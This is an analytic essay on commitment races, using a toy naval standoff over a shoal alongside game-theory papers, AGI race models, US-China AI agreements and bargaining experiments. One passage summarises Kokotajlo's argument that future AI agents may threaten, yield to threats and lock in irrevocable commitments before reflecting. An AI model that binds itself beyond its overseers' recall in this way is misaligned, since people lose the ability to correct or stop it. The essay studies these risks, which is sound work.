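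Fudenberg and Tirole find an exception when the gain from pre-empting is small enough. There is then also an equilibrium in which the firms wait and adopt late, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. Two navies can't copy this exactly, because two forces locked on the same shoal would fight. The nearest equivalent is for both to leave their lockouts unused. In the example, this arrangement becomes harder to sustain 11 months before the system is ready, when the payoff from committing first rises above −0.1.

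### Accidents that hurt both sides

In that example, hurrying harms only the navy that hurries. An immature system might instead start a battle by mistake, which would harm both sides.

Suppose an automated force causes an accidental battle with probability *a*, and otherwise wins the shoal for whoever deployed it first. The numbers are again illustrative. If North goes first, its average payoff is 1 − 11*a*. North's decision depends on what it thinks will happen if it holds back:

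- If nobody would automate, North can expect −0.1 from ordinary chicken. It goes first only if *a* is below 10%.
- If South would go first with an equally unsafe system, North can expect −1 − 9*a*. It goes first for any *a* below 100%.

At an accident risk of 50%, for example, North gets −4.5 by going first and −5.5 by going second. Both are far worse than −0.1, but −0.1 is not available if South is about to deploy. A more severe accident would not change North's preference for going first in that case, because the accident would harm North equally whichever side's machine caused it. If a battle meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the highest risk North would accept when nobody else was automating would fall from 10% to about 0.1%, but North would still go first against a rival about to deploy.

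*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same cancellation in a full pre-emption game. It models the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Two players choose when to deploy a technology whose value changes unpredictably over time. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would harm both. Because this harm appears in both players' payoffs, it drops out of the condition that determines when they deploy. The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though their risk-adjusted expected payoff is negative. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan suggests that the result plausibly applies to autonomous weapons too.

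Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players decide whether to start racing, while Tan's are already in a race and assume the rival will keep making progress. These two situations are much the same as North's two comparisons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers whether to race, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Governments in its model either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the payoffs from the shoal would also favour a pause, since racing would bring −0.65 instead of −0.1, but only if each government trusted the other to pause.

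The cancellation also requires the accident to hurt both sides equally, and many military accidents don't. When the American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, the loss fell on the coalition that was using it. If North suffered an extra loss of *L* when its machine caused the accidental battle, North would hold back whenever *aL* exceeded 2(1 − *a*). At an accident risk of 30%, an extra loss of about 4.7 would be enough. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about liability, finding that a large enough private penalty for unsafe deployment removes the suicide region. An agreement to share enough of the prize also removes it. Tan does not expect smaller disasters to slow the race by themselves, because they leave the prize intact.

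The danger of cancellation is therefore greatest for accidents that could start a war. A navy has good reasons of its own to fix vessels that sink each other, but less reason to delay deployment over a fault that might start a battle if it believes its rival will soon deploy vessels with the same fault.

### Why the second side might stop

One objection to the idea of an endless commitment race is that the loser has no reason to finish. Once South knows that North's vessels are locked, locking its own would lower its payoff from −1 to −10. Economists call commitments in chicken strategic substitutes, meaning that the more likely one side is to commit, the less the other wants to. If South learns of North's commitment before making its own, the race should end with only one side automated.

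The race could continue if commitments were strategic complements, meaning that each side had more reason to commit when its rival was likely to. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, work out when aggressive moves have this property. In their model, two countries control parts of a disputed territory, and each can challenge the other by irrevocably ordering its military to cross the dividing line. A challenger suffers a penalty, such as sanctions, whose size only it knows. If only one country challenges, the other can concede or fight. The best challenge is the largest claim that the other country would rather concede than fight over, so war breaks out only if both countries challenge, which binds them to incompatible claims.

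In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a country that crosses the line alone may also be more likely to win if the other resists. They call this a first-mover advantage, but in the terms used here it is a first-strike advantage. They find that challenges are always substitutes if there is no such advantage or if war is harmful enough, and become complements only when war does little harm and the advantage is large.

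To see why, suppose each country holds half the territory and its satisfaction is the square root of its share, so half is worth 0.71 and the whole is worth 1. War costs 0.1. The gains from challenging, before subtracting its private cost, are as follows.

| Chance that a lone challenger would win a war | Gain if the rival stays put | Gain if the rival challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0 |
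| 90% | 0.29 | 0.40 |

At 50%, challenges are substitutes, as in chicken, because a country that expects its rival to challenge has less reason to do so itself. At 90%, they are complements, because a country that stays put while its rival attacks has to concede everything, so it has more to gain by challenging too. Losing its own half lowers its payoff by 0.71, while winning the rival's half adds only 0.29, so fear of losing is a stronger motive than hope of gain. With these numbers, challenges switch from substitutes to complements at about 79%. If the harm from war exceeds 0.21, they are substitutes however large the first-strike advantage.

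The model also qualifies the earlier finding that collisions are rarer when a clash would be more damaging. When war would do little damage, making it somewhat more damaging increases the probability of conflict, because each country will concede more to avoid war, which tempts its rival to claim more. The probability falls only once war would be damaging enough for the challenged country to concede the whole territory.

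Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a version in which both countries decide to challenge but one may become committed first, leaving the other free to concede. This resembles the race with a detection lag, where both sides are bound only some of the time. They say that the extra detail adds no insight and assume for simplicity that both always become committed. That is reasonable for their question of whether moves are substitutes or complements, but their main model therefore does not show how the risk changes with how quickly each side learns of the other's commitment.

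They also note that if the territory is essentially indivisible, a first-strike advantage produces a winner-takes-all game of chicken instead of a spiral of fear. So if only one navy can hold the shoal, the two navies may still be playing chicken even when attacking first brings a large advantage. Complements are more plausible in a dispute over a long border, where each side can lose ground little by little.

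### Cheap fighting and fast fighting

Automated weapons could affect both of Baliga and Sjöström's conditions. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, argue that such weapons greatly reduce what a state loses by using force, since they risk few soldiers and cost little to deploy. But Sterbenz and Trager distinguish these losses from the total losses in a war. A strong state that sends machines against a weak one can expect to lose little overall. Against an equal, it still has to fear what the enemy can do to its cities and economy. By this reasoning, war between major powers would usually remain destructive enough for commitments to be substitutes, unless both sides expected the fighting to stay limited to machines.

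RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, applies a formal model to autonomous weapons in a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that the weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising its political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would only slightly increase American rivals' incentive to use force. The lower economic cost of fighting is the effect most directly relevant to whether the second side stops.

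Baliga and Sjöström find that when moves are substitutes, meaning that one country's aggression discourages the other's, a country benefits from visibly reducing what it would lose in a conflict, because its rival becomes more likely to hold back. Both countries might buy uncrewed forces for this reason. But if these forces reduced both countries' losses from war far enough, and attacking first brought a large advantage, they could turn a game of chicken into one where each side's aggression encourages the other's.

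A speed race continues because each side gains from automating whether or not the other does. Suppose an automated fleet beats a crewed one nine times in ten, while two fleets of the same kind are evenly matched. If South has a crewed fleet, automating raises North's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. If South has already automated, it raises North's chance from 10% to 50%. The gain is 40 percentage points either way. If South is also more likely to attack a slower fleet, automation is even more valuable to North. South has the same incentives, so both navies automate, and each still has an even chance of winning.

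The two kinds of race should look different from outside. A navy in a commitment race publicises its lockout, whereas a navy in a speed race may prefer to hide how its machines behave. The rival gives way after a successful commitment but tries to catch up after a successful improvement in speed. Determining whether states today are in either kind of race requires evidence about their actual programmes, which these models do not provide.

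A speed race can also create the conditions for a commitment race. Building an automated fleet takes years, and a rival can watch much of the work, but locking an existing fleet into a commitment might take a minute. Two navies that had automated for speed could therefore enter a crisis with a window measured in hours. With a 12-hour window and a one-hour lag, there is a 16% chance that both would be bound if both raced. A side that gives way in one crisis also has a reason to keep buying vessels, since it may hope to commit first in the next.

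### Committing before looking

The argument that the second side will stop assumes that it learns of the first side's commitment in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why a side might prefer not to find out. The essay is about future AI systems, but the reasoning applies to any agent that judges its actions only by their expected consequences. He writes that such agents are both bullies and cowards: they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, because once it knows, it will have to adapt.

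For Kokotajlo, who goes first depends on what each agent has learned, not on when it commits. Two agents may commit years apart without knowing about each other. He imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet, they are locked into war. The same could happen to two navies with purely defensive rules. North might program its vessels to fire on anything within twelve miles of the shoal, while South programs its own to patrol to within six miles of it and return fire. The first patrol would start a battle, even though neither navy had tried to win a game of chicken.

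One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves permanently, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. He is not certain that the problem is large.

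A government that accepted this logic might order its navy to lock the vessels as soon as any crisis began. If both governments did this, the window would shrink to almost nothing, and even a very short lag would be too long. This is a stronger reason to expect collisions than the race in the 30-day window, where a government still checks for news before it acts.

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument reply that a sensible agent would not reward a commitment made to exploit it. At the shoal, South could adopt a policy of fighting a locked force just often enough that North would gain nothing by locking it. If South yields with probability *y*, North's average payoff is 11*y* − 10, which is no better than the −0.1 from ordinary chicken when *y* is at most 90%, so South would need to fight one time in ten. If North locked its vessels anyway, South would lose 1.9 on average, instead of the 1 it would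 lose by always yielding, and would face a 10% risk of battle.

South's policy of resisting commitments deters North only if North knows about it and believes it before committing. South would also be tempted to abandon the policy once North was bound, because yielding would then be less harmful than resisting. The policy is therefore itself a commitment, and South has to establish it early. This would be easier if South had built a reputation for resisting over many disputes than in a first encounter between new kinds of forces.

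Another reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), first argued that an advanced AI could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim was that the proposed method might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from leading to disaster. This could help two governments that had each claimed 55% of a fishery. It would not help if both had claimed a shoal that only one navy can hold, because their claims would overlap completely.

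### Automating a signal instead of a response

A government might be able to use automation to show its resolve without giving up the option to back down. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that commits to a rule before it knows how much it will value a disputed object. The rule links its later resolve to a visible, costly action. An automated system could assess the government's resolve and carry out the action, for example by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. If a challenger attacks, people still decide whether to fight.

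A signal of resolve normally has to burden the sender, or a bluffing government would copy it. A defender bound by a rule cannot copy the signal later, so a minor action is enough if the challenger can recognise it. The best rule may reverse the signal's usual meaning. When the defender is likely to be resolved, a rule that makes an unresolved government act and lets a resolved one do nothing requires the burdensome action less often.

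Sawada and colleagues compare the committed signal with raising the penalty for backing down, as leaders do when they stake their reputations on a threat. If a state can make the penalty large enough, it does better than it would by signalling. But it may also fight more wars, because some challengers cannot be deterred and a government that would have conceded now has to fight them. If a state can create only a small penalty, the committed signal brings a higher payoff and less war.

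An automated lockout resembles a very large penalty for retreating, so a state with a reliable one might prefer it to a signal. However, only the defender can commit in this model. If the challenger also had a lockout, it could already be bound when the defender's took effect, and the defender would then have been better off with a system that only signalled.

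## Commitments that can be conditional, delayed or withdrawn

A navy can use a lockout to bind its vessels to a conditional commitment, a rule whose action depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. In the strait, for example, a simple rule could be to turn back if the other fleet was verifiably bound first, and otherwise to take the shoal and hold it.

Suppose both navies use this rule. North locks its vessels at 02:00 and South at 02:20, and news takes an hour to get through. With plain lockouts, the same timing led to a battle at dawn. Under this rule, South's vessels receive proof at 03:00 that North locked first, and they turn back, so South loses 1 instead of 10. The proof only has to arrive before the vessels meet, rather than before South commits, which leaves several hours. The vessels need a receiver that accepts proof of a rival's lockout but rejects orders from their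 own admiral.

The rule gives less protection against a fleet with a plain lockout. The conditional fleet turns back if the plain fleet was bound first, but if the plain fleet was bound second, neither turns back and they fight. The table below gives average payoffs, with North's listed first, when both navies commit before hearing from each other and each is equally likely to have been bound first.

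| | South uses the conditional rule | South uses a plain lockout |
|---|---|---|
| **North uses the conditional rule** | 0, 0 | −5.5, −4.5 |
| **North uses a plain lockout** | −4.5, −5.5 | −10, −10 |

If both navies are going to commit, each does better with the conditional rule whichever rule its rival uses, because the rule only changes what happens to a navy that was second. But the conditional rule is a weaker deterrent. If South knew well before the crisis that North would use a plain lockout, South would do best to stay out, losing 1 and letting North win the shoal. South has no reason to stay out against a conditional North, because it can join in and average 0.

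The rule also fails if the two fleets disagree about who was first. North's software might date a lockout from the moment somebody switches it on, which puts North ahead by 20 minutes. South's might date a foreign lockout from the moment South verifies it, which puts North's lockout at 03:00 and South ahead by 40 minutes. Both fleets then hold and fight. If this happens with probability *e*, each side averages −10*e*, so the rule beats ordinary chicken, which averages −0.1, only if *e* is below 1%. A shared clock and an agreed definition of "bound" would help. But the first side to lock still gets the advantage, so both navies would want to lock within minutes of a crisis starting, when the order is hardest to establish.

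### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a more general kind of conditional commitment. Each player submits a computer program that reads the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the shoal example, a navy might submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, turn back. Otherwise, hold." If both navies submit it, both turn back and get 0. If only one navy submits it, that navy holds, and the other can do no better than turn back and lose 1. Mutual yielding is therefore an equilibrium here, though it is not one in ordinary chicken.

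*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, shows that conditional commitments let two players sustain any average payoffs they could reach together, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results like this, in which a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Each player keeps the option of not committing.

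At the shoal, neither navy has to accept less than −1, since it can always yield. The two navies could therefore sustain mutual restraint, a coin toss for the shoal in every crisis, an arrangement in which North always wins, or one in which they fight in one crisis out of ten and both turn back in the other nine, which also averages −1. The theorem therefore shows that conditional commitments can prevent collisions, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

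Choosing among these arrangements can become a game of chicken. Suppose North's program awards the shoal by coin toss, South's awards it to the side with the nearer coast, and each refuses to back down if the other's program is different. The fleets then fight even though both governments proposed a peaceful settlement. If the programs test for identical text, an extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would also cause a battle. Programs that checked each other's behaviour could ignore the space, but the governments would still have to agree on who gets the shoal.

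One side can avoid such a mismatch by reading the other's choice before fixing its own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which two players can cooperate in either of two ways. Each gains 25 if they pick the same way and loses 999 if they don't. A player who can find out the other's choice in advance matches it. Two navies could not do this if each had fixed its program before reading the other's.

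### What it takes to be readable

Program equilibrium requires each side to read the other's rule and trust that it is the real one. Kovařík and colleagues study the case where only one side can read the other's rule, and has to pay to do so. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. Honest management would earn each of them $25,000, but the company could program the AI to steal everything. If Alice cannot check the program, she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to test it first, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times in six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

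In a contest like chicken, being able to read the other side's program can be a disadvantage. Kovařík and colleagues show that when reading has a benefit of its own, so that a player always does it, the player whose program is read in effect commits first. In one of their games, this reduces the payoff of the player who reads from 2 to 1. If only South could read the other side's software, North could install a plain lockout, let South find it, and take the shoal. South would be better off if everyone knew that it couldn't read North's software, just as Schelling's bargainer gains when mail can't reach him.

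Navies have strong reasons to keep such software secret. A predictable weapon is easy to defeat, as Leys points out. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that disclosure might help an adversary make its own systems more reliable, and so more effective. A navy could publish only the few lines of code that govern how its vessels act at the shoal and keep its targeting software secret. South would then have to believe that those lines were running on the vessels and that nobody would replace them after the inspection.

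CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from an American security think tank, says a rival would probably not believe some automated threats, such as a claim that a machine will start a war in response to some action and that no leader could stop it. If that is right, an unconditional lockout, which leaders cannot override, deters less than its owner hopes, and a navy gives up less deterrence by replacing it with a conditional one.

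The more recent *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require agents to read each other's programs. Each AI agent proposes its own next action, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The system enforces the plan if every agent commits; otherwise, all of them choose freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. They also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and report higher returns than with several other methods.

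The same procedure would work at the shoal with the payoffs used here. If both navies propose to turn back, accepting gives each 0, while declining returns them to ordinary chicken, which is worth −0.1 to each. If South proposes to hold while North turns back, North declines, because −0.1 is better than the −1 it would get by accepting. In this model, agents can bind themselves only by joint consent, but a navy with its own lockout could use it before the proposals were made.

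### Making the collision less harmful

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2021) considers people who delegate a game to representatives, such as software, and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. A change to the instructions is safe if it leaves neither side worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

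Suppose both navies replace their vessels' live ammunition with rounds that only disable an engine, but don't change the software that decides whether to hold or turn back. The fleets fight in the same cases as before, but each loses 3 instead of 10 in a battle. The governments don't have to estimate how often the fleets will collide or agree on who should get the shoal.

The benefit depends on the vessels still acting as though a battle would cost 10. In ordinary chicken, they would still collide in 1% of crises, and each side's average payoff would rise from −0.1 to −0.03. If programmers instead adjusted the software to the new stakes, each fleet would stand firm in a third of crises. They would collide in 11%, and the average payoff would fall to −0.33. People who learned of the change would also be harder to deter. A government that once yielded at a 10% risk of battle would now yield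 only if the risk exceeded 33%.

China and India's border agreements have a similar effect. CNAS reports that they did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas but probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. We can't tell from this case whether troops who expected no gunfire were more willing to fight.

### Time limits, pauses and notice

Militaries could also reduce the risk without letting anyone inspect their software, for example by limiting how long a lockout lasts. Suppose the fleets would meet at 06:00 and each lockout lasts three hours. North would regain control at 05:00 and South at 05:20, so both could still turn back. But a limit that expires before the fleets could meet gives up most of the deterrent value, because a rival that knows the limit can wait for the lockout to end and has little reason to yield.

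Equal time limits can even make it a disadvantage to commit first. If each lockout lasts three hours and 50 minutes, North's ends at 05:50 and South's at 06:10. Because North committed first, only North can turn back in the last ten minutes before the meeting, so it has to yield. This would discourage a race to lock early, but might encourage each navy to wait and lock just after its rival.

A time limit that expires after the fleets meet preserves nearly all of the deterrent value, but it can only shorten the battle, not prevent it. That may still matter if governments agree to a ceasefire but cannot recall autonomous weapons that have lost contact. CNAS warns of this possibility and compares it with the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which was fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty but before the news arrived.

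A built-in pause puts a delay between the order to lock the vessels and the lock itself. Suppose each navy announces its order immediately, the news takes an hour to reach the other navy, and an order lapses if the navy that gave it learns of an earlier one. If both navies use a pause of slightly more than an hour, the navy that orders second always learns of the first order before its own lock takes effect. Its order then lapses, so the two navies can't both lock their vessels without knowing of each other's orders, and the first navy still wins the shoal.

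The choice is harder for a navy that pauses alone. If North pauses but South's vessels lock instantly, South might lock them just before it hears from North, and North would learn of this almost two hours after giving its own order. North therefore needs a pause of about two hours to be sure of avoiding a collision. But if the pause is any longer, South can wait for North's announcement and then lock its vessels, knowing that North will find out in time to cancel. North would then lose the shoal every time, so its lockout wouldn't deter South.

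Advance notice works over a longer period. A government could promise to announce a week ahead that its vessels in a disputed area will start acting without human approval. Its rival could then learn of the commitment before it became irreversible. In *Dr. Strangelove*, this would have meant announcing the doomsday device before switching it on. Notice does little to weaken a commitment's credibility, since the rival has to know about the commitment anyway, but it gives the rival a week to respond. This is a bigger drawback for a navy that automated for speed and wanted to surprise its opponent.

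### Secret talks and convenient excuses

Agreeing to negotiate in secret, an idea from Schelling, can stop ministers from making public promises that would prevent them from recalling the fleet once the lockout expires. It can't unlock a vessel. CNAS makes a similar case for private talks between militaries, where officials may feel less pressure to save face. The governments give up the leverage of public promises but keep whatever leverage they get from their machines.

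Schelling also describes how a bargainer can escape a commitment by reinterpreting it. A bargainer who needs to retreat looks for an excuse that the opponent will find convincing, and the opponent may help provide one. For example, a minister who has sworn to keep foreign warships away from the shoal might accept foreign fishery inspectors.

Machines can't do this for themselves. CNAS points out that people can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. If both fleets are locked, an excuse can therefore help only after the battle, when the two governments might agree to call it a malfunction and avoid further escalation. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to convince a rival that an incident involving software was an accident. Using the excuse once might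 also make a government's next lockout a weaker deterrent, because the rival would expect any battle to stay limited.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS proposes an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment and set up regular consultations. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near each other. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline when something went wrong.

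CNAS suggests that states could adopt a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if fired upon. If both fleets at the strait followed this rule, neither would open fire when they reached the shoal. One attraction of the rule is that each side can watch what the other's vessels do, even though it can't see their code.

This would remove most of the deterrent value of a lockout. If a standoff at the shoal counts as a draw, South gets 0 by sending its vessels and −1 by holding them back, so it has no reason to let North have the shoal. North's machines would still deter an attack, but they would no longer keep South's vessels away. The rule would also be hard to maintain if the first salvo usually decided the battle. CNAS notes that submarines in the First World War could not follow the rules for stopping ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

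States could instead agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, which would stop the fleets from meeting. Neither navy could then use a lockout to claim the shoal. CNAS expects such agreements to be hardest to reach where they are most needed, because a government may feel that staying out weakens its territorial claim.

The record of similar agreements is mixed. CNAS describes the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a perceived success, while Horowitz says it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The United States and China signed agreements on maritime and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. The agreement on autonomous systems was still a proposal when Horowitz discussed it in 2026. He expects it to work best in peacetime, when states have more reason to notify each other, and notes that some doubt would always remain about how autonomous a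 system was.

### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel was still being set up in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. By late November, there appeared to be no public report that the line was operating.

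It is also unclear what information the channel would carry. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, responsibility for oversight is spread across several agencies.

For two locked fleets, such a channel could deliver news of a commitment sooner. It would not weaken deterrence, but a bluffing government would send the same message as one that had committed. Faster news could also lead more governments to race, as the calculations on detection lag showed, unless the lag became very short. The planned work on military crisis communications is closer to what the fleets would need than a line for reporting AI incidents.

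A second understanding deals with automation more directly. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements released after the talks did not mention the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

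The understanding's effect on lockouts depends on what counts as human involvement, which Centrum.cz also identifies as an open question. If a commander only has to approve the operation as a whole, an admiral who switches on a twelve-hour lockout has complied, and two such admirals could still send their fleets into a battle that neither could stop. If a person has to confirm each attack, the understanding rules out lockouts and any deterrence they provide.

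## Laboratory and survey experiments

The models assume that each side works out its best choice and expects its rival to do the same. Experimenters have put people in similar positions, usually with a few euros at stake. Most people who can bind themselves ask for less than they could get according to the models. In contests that escalate one step at a time, many continue past the optimal stopping point in the models.

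The best-known early experiment is the trucking game, which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published in 1960. Two players each run a truck company, Acme or Bolt, and earn more the faster their truck arrives. Each chooses between a short route that only one truck can use at a time and a long route that reduces the profit, as PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* describes. The players sit in separate cubicles and can't talk to each other. If both send their trucks down the short route, neither gets through until one backs up. The game resembles a slow version of chicken, because both players lose money for every second of the standoff.

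Some players also had a gate that could close the road to the other truck. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and each player made a profit on average. When only Acme had a gate, conflict followed and profits fell. Pairs lost the most when both Acme and Bolt had gates.

A gate is a threat rather than a commitment, because Acme can reopen it at any time and Bolt can reasonably wait in the hope that it will. In *"Locking-in" effects during a game of Chicken*, Deutsch and Lewicki (1970) moved from studying gates to studying locking in, the tactic closest to that of the two fleets.

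Sharing a one-lane road depends on each driver expecting the other to give way next time. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado et al. (2023) use the game of chicken on such a road to study cars that partly drive themselves. They warn that these machines could strengthen or weaken the norms people use to coordinate, and that the change could be lasting. They study civilian traffic, but a navy whose vessels never give way also leaves its neighbour little reason to give way next time.

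### Twelve euros and a binding demand

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested irrevocable commitments on 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each round, a proposer made a responder a take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide 12 euros. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

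A third of the students played this game with no way to commit. Another third played a version in which the responder could first commit to refusing anything below an amount she chose, and the proposer saw that amount before making his offer. The rest played a version in which both players could commit at the same time, the responder to a minimum she would accept and the proposer to a minimum he would keep. Nobody could revoke a commitment, and commitments never failed. If the two minimums added up to more than 12 euros, deadlock was certain.

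If the players care only about money, the proposer gets everything in the game without commitments, because a responder gains nothing by refusing even a tiny offer. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros. The proposer would then keep 2, no less than he would get from a deadlock.

When both can commit, the responder should still demand 10 and the proposer should remain uncommitted. He will see her demand before he makes his offer, so he can offer that amount and keep the rest. Committing himself gains him nothing and might cause a deadlock. Schelling's example of bargainers who exchange binding offers by post suggests a worse outcome, in which both sides demand too much and neither can retreat.

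The students playing as responders never demanded 10 euros, and their most common demand was 6, exactly half. Proposers also committed themselves, although they had nothing to gain from it, and they too settled on about half. By the last rounds of the two-sided version, nearly every commitment was for 5 or 6 euros and almost every pair reached a deal. Agreement was then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the game without commitments, where responders kept refusing small offers.

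By the last round, responders in the two-sided version earned about 2.40 euros more per round than responders who could not commit. Proposers earned about as much as they did without commitments. They kept a smaller share of each deal, but fewer deals failed.

The students came close to full agreement only because almost nobody demanded more than half. When demands are binding, a pair deadlocks if one student demands half and the other demands more. If one student in ten had demanded 7 euros and the rest 6, 19% of pairs would have deadlocked.

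The students also needed practice to reach deals. In the two-sided version, the chance of a deal rose by about two percentage points a round as ambitious demands became rarer. After each round, students saw what they and their opponent had demanded and earned, then faced a new opponent. Two navies with new weapons would be as inexperienced as students in the first round, and they might fight a battle before either had learned much.

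### Why the students stopped at half

A simple taste for equal shares does not explain these results. In the game without commitments, proposers kept about 60% of the money on average and became more demanding over time. Responders who were the only ones able to commit had almost the same incentives as those proposers, yet they asked for little more than half.

Random mistakes do not explain the results either. A common economic model, in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, predicts that proposers would commit to less than responders do, because an uncommitted proposer can adjust to whatever the responder demands. But in the last round of the two-sided version, the two groups' commitments were indistinguishable.

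Chlaß and Miettinen favour explanations based on how each player treats the other's options. A responder who binds herself to 10 euros leaves the proposer with nothing worth having, and he may refuse out of spite. If she binds herself to 6, an equal split remains possible, and he has a reason to reciprocate. The students judged moral arguments in a questionnaire after the game, and those who reasoned in terms of equal rights tended to behave as this explanation predicts.

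The willingness to refuse out of spite resembles the policy of fighting a locked force one time in ten. A responder who expects some proposers to give up money rather than accept an insulting demand has good reason to demand less, even if nobody announces a policy in advance. This protection would be lost if the proposer could no longer refuse, or were a machine that always accepted the best remaining payoff.

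### Why half a shoal is harder

Two commitments can be compatible when the sides are dividing money. If each side binds itself to demanding 6 of the 12 euros, both get what they demanded. At the shoal, one navy's commitment to hold is compatible only with the other's commitment to turn back. Neither demand corresponds to an equal split, so the two governments can't rely on a shared sense of fairness to settle which of them should give way.

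Governments can sometimes divide such a prize by taking turns. Each navy would then get 1 in one crisis and −1 in the next, averaging 0, slightly better than the −0.1 from ordinary chicken. But the navy that gives way first gets only a promise in return. In the trucking game, players could keep their promises quickly because the next trip soon followed. A government that expects the other side to fortify the shoal before the next crisis would not accept such a promise.

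Deadlock was also a mild outcome in Jena. A proposer who reached a deadlock got 2 euros, the same as he would have kept by giving in to a demand for 10. A responder who reached one got nothing, the same as she would have got by giving in completely. In chicken, a clash is much worse than yielding, which could make people at a real strait more cautious than the students, who risked only a few euros. The students' median earnings for the whole session were 11 euros, and the lowest were 5.

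For the same reason, the experiment is more relevant to the bargaining models than to chicken. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, in which attempts to commit can fail and neither side has the right to make the final offer, predicts frequent conflict. The Jena results suggest that this prediction is too pessimistic for people dividing money, although they do not refute it.

### Partial commitments and hired negotiators

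People who can choose how firmly to commit often leave themselves a way out. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for accepting less. The proposer saw both before making an offer.

Suppose a responder says she will take no less than 6 euros and sets herself a penalty of 2 for accepting less. If the proposer offers 5, she can accept, pay the penalty, and keep 3, which is better than nothing. A proposer who works this out can ignore her stated minimum. If the penalty is 6, she would lose money by accepting any offer below 6, so her demand is credible. Proposers in the experiment conceded more to credible commitments, yet responders commonly chose partial ones, like the penalty of 2.

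A government might do the same with an automated force by keeping a recall code. The experiment suggests that a rival that knew about the code would concede less. This result does not extend to secret codes, because everyone in the experiment could see the penalties.

Chen and colleagues also let proposers commit, and varied whether responders learned of this before making their own commitments. Responders behaved the same either way. This counts against the argument that the second side in a commitment race will stop once it hears that the first is bound. The responders were risking a failed deal, not a battle, so they had less reason to adjust than an admiral would. Still, the result suggests that a shorter detection lag may not always prevent a collision. In Jena, however, merely knowing that proposers could commit lowered responders' demands slightly, by about 34 cents in the last round.

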